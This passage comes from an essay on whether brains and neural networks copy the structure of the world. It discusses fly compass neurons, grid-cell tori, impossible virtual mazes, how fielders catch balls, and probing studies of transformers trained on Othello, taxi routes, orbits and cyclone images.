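This case supports Gładziejewski's view about as strongly as any could. The ring resembles the set of possible headings, it guides steering, it works in the dark, and landmarks correct it when it drifts. It can also be wrong. When the bump jumps, the fly turns off the course it was correctly holding, because its internal heading is now false. But the ring copies only heading. It contains nothing about what the landmarks are or how they behave, so Clark could fairly call it a frugal model built for steering. The ring is evidence that the fly's brain copies the structure of one variable that matters to the fly, which is much less than copying the world's causal structure.

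### A torus that does not depend on the room

Grid cells are neurons in and around the entorhinal cortex of rats and other mammals. Each fires when the animal is at any of many places on the floor, and these places form a hexagonal pattern. Cells whose patterns have the same spacing belong to one *module*. When a rat walks one spacing along a line of the pattern, the module's activity returns to its starting state, and the same happens along a second line at an angle to the first. Theorists had therefore predicted that a module's joint activity would lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which closes on itself in two directions.

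Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, tested this in six modules of grid cells, which they identified among 7,671 neurons recorded in three rats. They treated the activity at each moment as a point in a space with one dimension per cell, compressed the cloud of points to six dimensions, and counted its holes. A torus is a single connected piece with two independent loops and one enclosed cavity. All six modules had this signature while the rats explored a square arena, and it was clearer than in any of 1,000 shuffled versions of the data. In five of the six, position on the torus predicted the cells' activity better than the rat's position in the arena did.

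The torus persisted when the rats ran on a wheel-shaped track that distorted the hexagonal pattern. It also appeared in five modules during rapid-eye-movement sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* (2024) reports the same shape in mice that ran on a wheel with their heads fixed, and so could move in only one dimension.

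The torus is not a copy of the floor, because places one spacing apart share a state and a single module cannot tell them apart. Several modules together can distinguish more places. On a straight path, a module that repeats every 40 centimetres and another that repeats every 50 return to the same joint state only every two metres.

The torus also does not come from the animals' present surroundings, since it persists in sleep and is two-dimensional even when the task is not. It is more like graph paper than a map, because it is a general coordinate system onto which the brain can place any room. Defenders of structural copying can still argue that the torus matches the structure of movement in space, but it is not evidence that the brain copies the layout of a particular environment.

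Gardner and colleagues recorded the activity without altering it, so their study cannot show that rats use the torus to navigate. The torus also depends on more than how the cells map space. Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) found in *The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology* that rhythmic brain activity plays a key part in making the torus appear, although shifting the spikes by about a tenth of a second made little difference.

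### Has anyone observed a representation?

Eric Thomson and Gualtiero Piccinini argued in 2018 that neuroscientists observe and manipulate neural representations, and that these are therefore no more speculative than other things biologists study in the laboratory. In a 2024 reply, Facchin examined descriptions of neural activity at different scales and concluded that none describes a structural representation. He has since written that the supposed observations may have been mistaken.

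Facchin notes that Thomson and Piccinini adopt Gładziejewski's map-like account of representation. Whether such a representation has been observed in the fly depends on whether the thing observed is a single bump of activity or the set of possible bumps. The fly's ring contains only one bump at any moment, and that bump has no parts that stand for north, east and south. The set of *possible* bumps does resemble the set of possible headings, but Facchin's objection that such a set is an abstraction applies here too.

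The fly's ring gives Thomson and Piccinini a better answer than most cases would. Its wedges are always present, whichever of them is active, and Kim and colleagues found that neighbouring wedges excite each other while distant ones compete. The relation "next to" therefore exists in the tissue and has effects there, as exploitable similarity requires. Facchin could reply that this wiring moves the representation but isn't the representation itself. That reply wouldn't dispute the experimental findings, only which part of the fly's compass to call the representation.

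Facchin's objection applies more strongly to the torus. The doughnut shape appears only when an experimenter plots many moments of grid-cell activity together, and no one has found grid cells arranged in that shape in the tissue. Under Facchin's later distinction, the torus is evidence for a structural space but not for a structural map.

### Mazes that no flat map can show

People find their way around buildings well, but their estimates of direction are typically off by 20 to 100 degrees. These errors could come from a poor mental map or from something that is not a map. To test which, Warren, Rothman and colleagues (2017), in *Wormholes in virtual space*, built a maze that no consistent map could fit.

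Thirty-nine people wearing virtual-reality headsets walked through a hedge maze, 11 metres square, that contained eight objects. About half had an ordinary maze. For the rest, two corridors contained "wormholes", where the display moved the walker by six or ten metres and turned the maze by 90 degrees without any visible jump. Everyone learned to walk from a home position to each object along paths without wormholes, so they had the information needed to place all the objects on one map.

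Some participants then had to find routes between objects inside the maze. Others reached one object, and then the walls vanished and they had to walk straight to where they thought another object was.

| | Ordinary maze | Wormhole maze |
|---|---|---|
| Training trials needed per object | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Walks that used the wormhole route, or its counterpart | 28% | 84% |
| Average length of route | 12.3 m | 6.4 m |
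| Average error of shortcuts | 4° | 37° |
| Mismatch between the shortcut from A to B and the one from B to A | 9° | 75° |

The experiment detected no sign that the wormholes made the maze harder to learn, and nobody in this experiment noticed them. But the wormholes shifted people's shortcuts towards where each object would be if they added up the distances and turns along the wormhole route. Adding them up this way predicts an error of 45 degrees. People who could walk correctly from home to an object headed for a different spot when they set out for the same object from elsewhere. In a second experiment, with 11 people, the remembered directions of two neighbouring objects had swapped order in 66 per cent of cases.

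Warren and colleagues conclude that people store a *labelled graph*, a network of places joined by paths with rough lengths and angles, without a common system of coordinates. This counts against the idea that people store an accurate flat map, but it is compatible with structural similarity. The maze itself had no single consistent layout, so a graph that includes the wormholes describes it better than any flat map could. Participants had learned a structure that resembled the paths open to them, which is close to Williams's idea that a model copies the part of the environment that matters for what the organism does.

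Even the case against a flat map is weaker than it first appears. Baumann and Mallot (2023), in *Metric information in cognitive maps*, searched for the flat layout that best fitted the distances and angles in the labelled graph of the maze. The resulting map was consistent but necessarily inaccurate, and it predicted the shortcuts as well as the graph did. Warren and colleagues had compared the graph only with an undistorted map, so their data rule out an accurate map but not a distorted one.

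People seem to have formed such a false but consistent map in another impossible space. In *Mental Representations of Impossible Non-Euclidean Environments* (McAvan and McNamara, 2026), 64 people explored two virtual rooms side by side. For half of them, each room was 4.1 metres long but the two together occupied only 7.2 metres, so the rooms overlapped by a metre. These people walked from the hallway to the remembered position of an invisible object about as accurately as the others did, missing by 34 centimetres on average compared with 32. But when they arranged the objects on a map, their maps fitted two ordinary, shorter rooms better than the rooms they had explored, on two of three measures. None of them mentioned anything impossible about the space.

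The false map was good enough for walking to each object, but it badly misrepresented how the rooms were related. Participants were asked to imagine standing at one object and point to another. Where the overlap had reversed the true direction, their average error was 82 degrees, compared with 17 in the ordinary rooms. Results were similar in mazes with wormholes. Muryy and Glennerster (2021), in *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments*, found that people usually took the shortest route, although earlier work had found gross errors when people pointed in such a maze.

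### Does a fielder need to know about gravity?

Clark's main example of doing without a detailed model is a fielder who runs so that the ball rises steadily in her view. Warren also tested this strategy, with Fink and Foo. Players wearing headsets chased virtual balls in a space 40 feet square, and the experimenters sent some balls along physically impossible paths (Brown Alumni Magazine, *How to Catch a Fly Ball*, 2010). For these balls, a player who calculated the landing point from the launch and the laws of motion would run to the wrong place. The players instead kept tracking the ball and ran forwards or backwards to cancel its optical acceleration. Warren concluded that this contradicts theories that people carry a model of the world and its physical laws in their heads (Brown University, 2010).

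That conclusion now looks too strong. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, point out that many theories predict nearly the same running paths under normal gravity, so they varied the gravity. They propose that a fielder combines what she sees with two things she already knows, the size of the ball and the strength of gravity. If the ball has diameter s and takes up a small angle θ in her view, its distance is s/θ. Multiplying that by the rate γ̇ at which her line of sight rises gives the ball's upward speed at launch. A ball thrown up at speed v returns after 2v/g, so:

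time in flight = 2sγ̇ / (gθ)

Suppose the ball stays up for 3.5 seconds under gravity 10 per cent stronger than normal. It must leave the ground 10 per cent faster than it would for the same flight time under normal gravity, so a fielder who assumes normal gravity will expect it to stay up for 3.85 seconds. A fielder who cancels optical acceleration uses neither gravity nor the ball's size, and so would not make this mistake.

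Aguado and López-Moliner analysed data from 11 of their 12 participants. Each ran to catch 900 virtual soccer balls, with gravity and ball size either normal or 10 per cent above or below. Their paths and timing fitted the predictive model well. This is evidence that people use a fact about the world that Clark's fielder could do without. The task may have encouraged them to use it, however, because the ball vanished for the last tenth of its flight and they had to press a button when they thought it had returned to eye height, which nobody could judge from optical acceleration alone.

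The fielder in this proposal still doesn't need a full Newtonian calculation of the ball's flight. She updates her estimate as she runs, using a model with a few optical variables and two constants. But she must also decide before running whether she can reach the ball. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, found that people do not base this judgment on the ball's optical acceleration. The simple strategy may well explain much of how fielders steer toward the ball, but catching it also seems to draw on knowledge of gravity and of how fast they can run.

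### Networks trained in known worlds

Experimenters can record every unit in an artificial network, and they often know exactly what produced its training data. A well-known early test used the board game Othello, in which players place discs and flip those they trap. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained a *probe*, a small second network, to identify what was on each square from the first network's activity, and its answers were mostly right.

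They also changed the network's activity until the probe's output matched a different board. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the new board, even when no real game could have produced that board. This shows that the network was using something like a board to make its predictions, and it is the same kind of evidence as the fly's turn after its bump jumps.

It does not favour copying over the view that only the observations must match. In games of random legal moves, what can happen next depends only on the board and whose turn it is. Board positions are therefore nearly the same as predictive states, and any perfect predictor would have to distinguish nearly all of them.

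Adam Shai and colleagues (2024) chose worlds in which the two differ more clearly. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on symbols from small hidden-state sources like those in the section on perfect prediction. An ideal observer's beliefs about such a source can form a fractal pattern, and a linear probe recovered that pattern from the networks' activity. The networks also distinguished some beliefs that implied the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones.

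This shows that training a network to predict the next symbol can produce more structure than that task requires. The networks still may not represent hidden states. As with the two-state source, a linear probe could often recover the beliefs just as well from a network that stored only predictions of future symbols, if it stored enough of them.

### Decoding and use

A probe can find structure that the system never uses. Recall the fair coin and the hidden lamp, where heads tends to switch the lamp on and tails tends to switch it off. Suppose a network keeps a record of the last three flips, written as 1 for heads and 0 for tails, for reasons that have nothing to do with the lamp. The probability that the lamp is on is:

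p = (2/3 × last flip) + (2/9 × the one before) + (2/27 × the one before that) + a remainder of at most 1/27

A linear probe could therefore recover p from this network to within 0.02. An experimenter might claim that the network has a belief about the lamp, even though it has only a short memory for coin flips and the lamp affects nothing the network predicts.

A failed probe can mislead too, because researchers may have tested for the wrong code. Li and colleagues found that a simple linear probe did badly at identifying black and white discs in the Othello network. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe did well at identifying *mine* and *yours*, the discs of the player about to move and those of the opponent. The network had encoded the board in an easily readable form, but relative to the player about to move instead of by colour.

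Changing the activity is a better test of whether the system uses it, because changing unused activity has no further effects. But the change may put the system in a state it never enters by itself, and the effects may then reveal little about how it normally works. Kim and colleagues could answer this worry because their artificial bump behaved like a natural one after the laser was off.

A change that has no effect is also hard to interpret. The system may hold the same information elsewhere, or may need it only at certain times. Kim and colleagues found that their change to the fly's compass did not significantly disturb flight. From that result alone, one could have concluded that the fly ignores its compass, but the later experiments produced turns by moving the bump while a fly was steering towards a goal.

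### Good predictions from incoherent models

Researchers can also test a network's internal model from its predictions alone, by checking whether they are consistent with one another. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi rides through New York. The networks almost always gave legal turns, and a probe could usually identify the current junction from their activity. A network with a consistent street map should have allowed the same continuations after any two routes that led to the same junction with the same destination still ahead, but the networks often did not. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map implied by a network's directions, it contained physically impossible streets. The networks also became much less reliable when forced to take detours.

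The network's average success therefore hid many cases where it treated histories differently that a perfect predictor would have treated alike. This result is consistent with the theorems about perfect prediction, because the network was only nearly perfect, and only on familiar rides. It illustrates how little such a network needs to get right about a city to make errors only rarely.

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted planets' positions very accurately, then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. The forces it predicted did not follow Newton's law, and the formula that best described them changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

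This network predicted well, and it may have had a correct model of the orbits in terms that the new task could not easily use. An orbit is an ellipse, and someone who knows its shape and timing can extend it without any idea of force, as Kepler did before Newton. The result still fits the behavioural view well, because predicting positions did not require the network to learn the law that generated them, at least not in a form that carried over to another question.

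### Storms that look alike

Yao, Polesello and colleagues (2026), in *The Perception-Physics Paradox*, put the question of copying directly to networks trained on images. They ask whether a network's activity z is *structurally isomorphic* to a physical system's state y, by which they mean:

z = Ay + a small error

Here A is a fixed linear map that never maps two different states to the same point, and the error must stay small under all conditions. If this holds, a linear probe can recover the state from the activity, changes in the activity match changes in the state, and the recovered quantities obey the physical laws that connect the real ones. Yao and colleagues also prove that if a network has the first two of these properties, its activity would keep tracking the system after someone intervened on the system's physical state, with an error that grows at most in proportion to time.

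Their test case is the tropical cyclone. They collected satellite images and weather records of 3,928 storms from 1980 to 2024 and gave the images to several general-purpose vision networks without further training. The state to recover was the air pressure at the storm's centre, which is lower in stronger storms, and the storm's highest sustained wind.

For moderate storms the networks did fairly well. Below 980 hectopascals, all three tests went wrong:

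- Errors in the estimated pressure rose in every family of networks, and more of them were worse than simply guessing the average.
- Changes in activity over three hours matched changes in pressure less and less well, and worst of all below 920 hectopascals.
- For a given central pressure, storms near the equator should have faster winds than those further away. The recovered values misjudged this difference by about 20 per cent in moderate storms and 55 per cent in intense ones.

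Intense storms have a clear eye and look much alike, so two with central pressures of 905 and 915 hectopascals can produce nearly the same activity. In the strongest network, the number of directions in which activity varied substantially fell by about 60 per cent. But the networks could still estimate pressure well on a weather agency's records of storms that were not in the probe's training data, so that test alone would not have revealed the problem.

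Yao and colleagues took more care than most to rule out a fault in the probe. They balanced the numbers of moderate and intense storms and tried more powerful nonlinear probes, which showed the same gap. They also trained a network from scratch to estimate pressure from the images, and it did better on intense storms. The images therefore contain information that the general-purpose networks largely fail to make available.

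This is strong evidence that good average performance does not guarantee a match with the physical state. It is weaker evidence about what prediction requires, because nobody had trained these networks to predict storms. They had learned to distinguish what mattered for their original training on images, which presumably did not include a difference of ten hectopascals between two storms with similar eyes. Defenders of action-oriented models would expect this, though a network is not an animal and its training goal is not survival.

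If a network passed all three tests, its activity would be isomorphic to a summary of a cyclone, but the network would not contain a copy of the cyclone itself. The summary consists of two numbers, central pressure and peak wind, which meteorologists chose because they help predict damage. Many different storms share the same pair of values.
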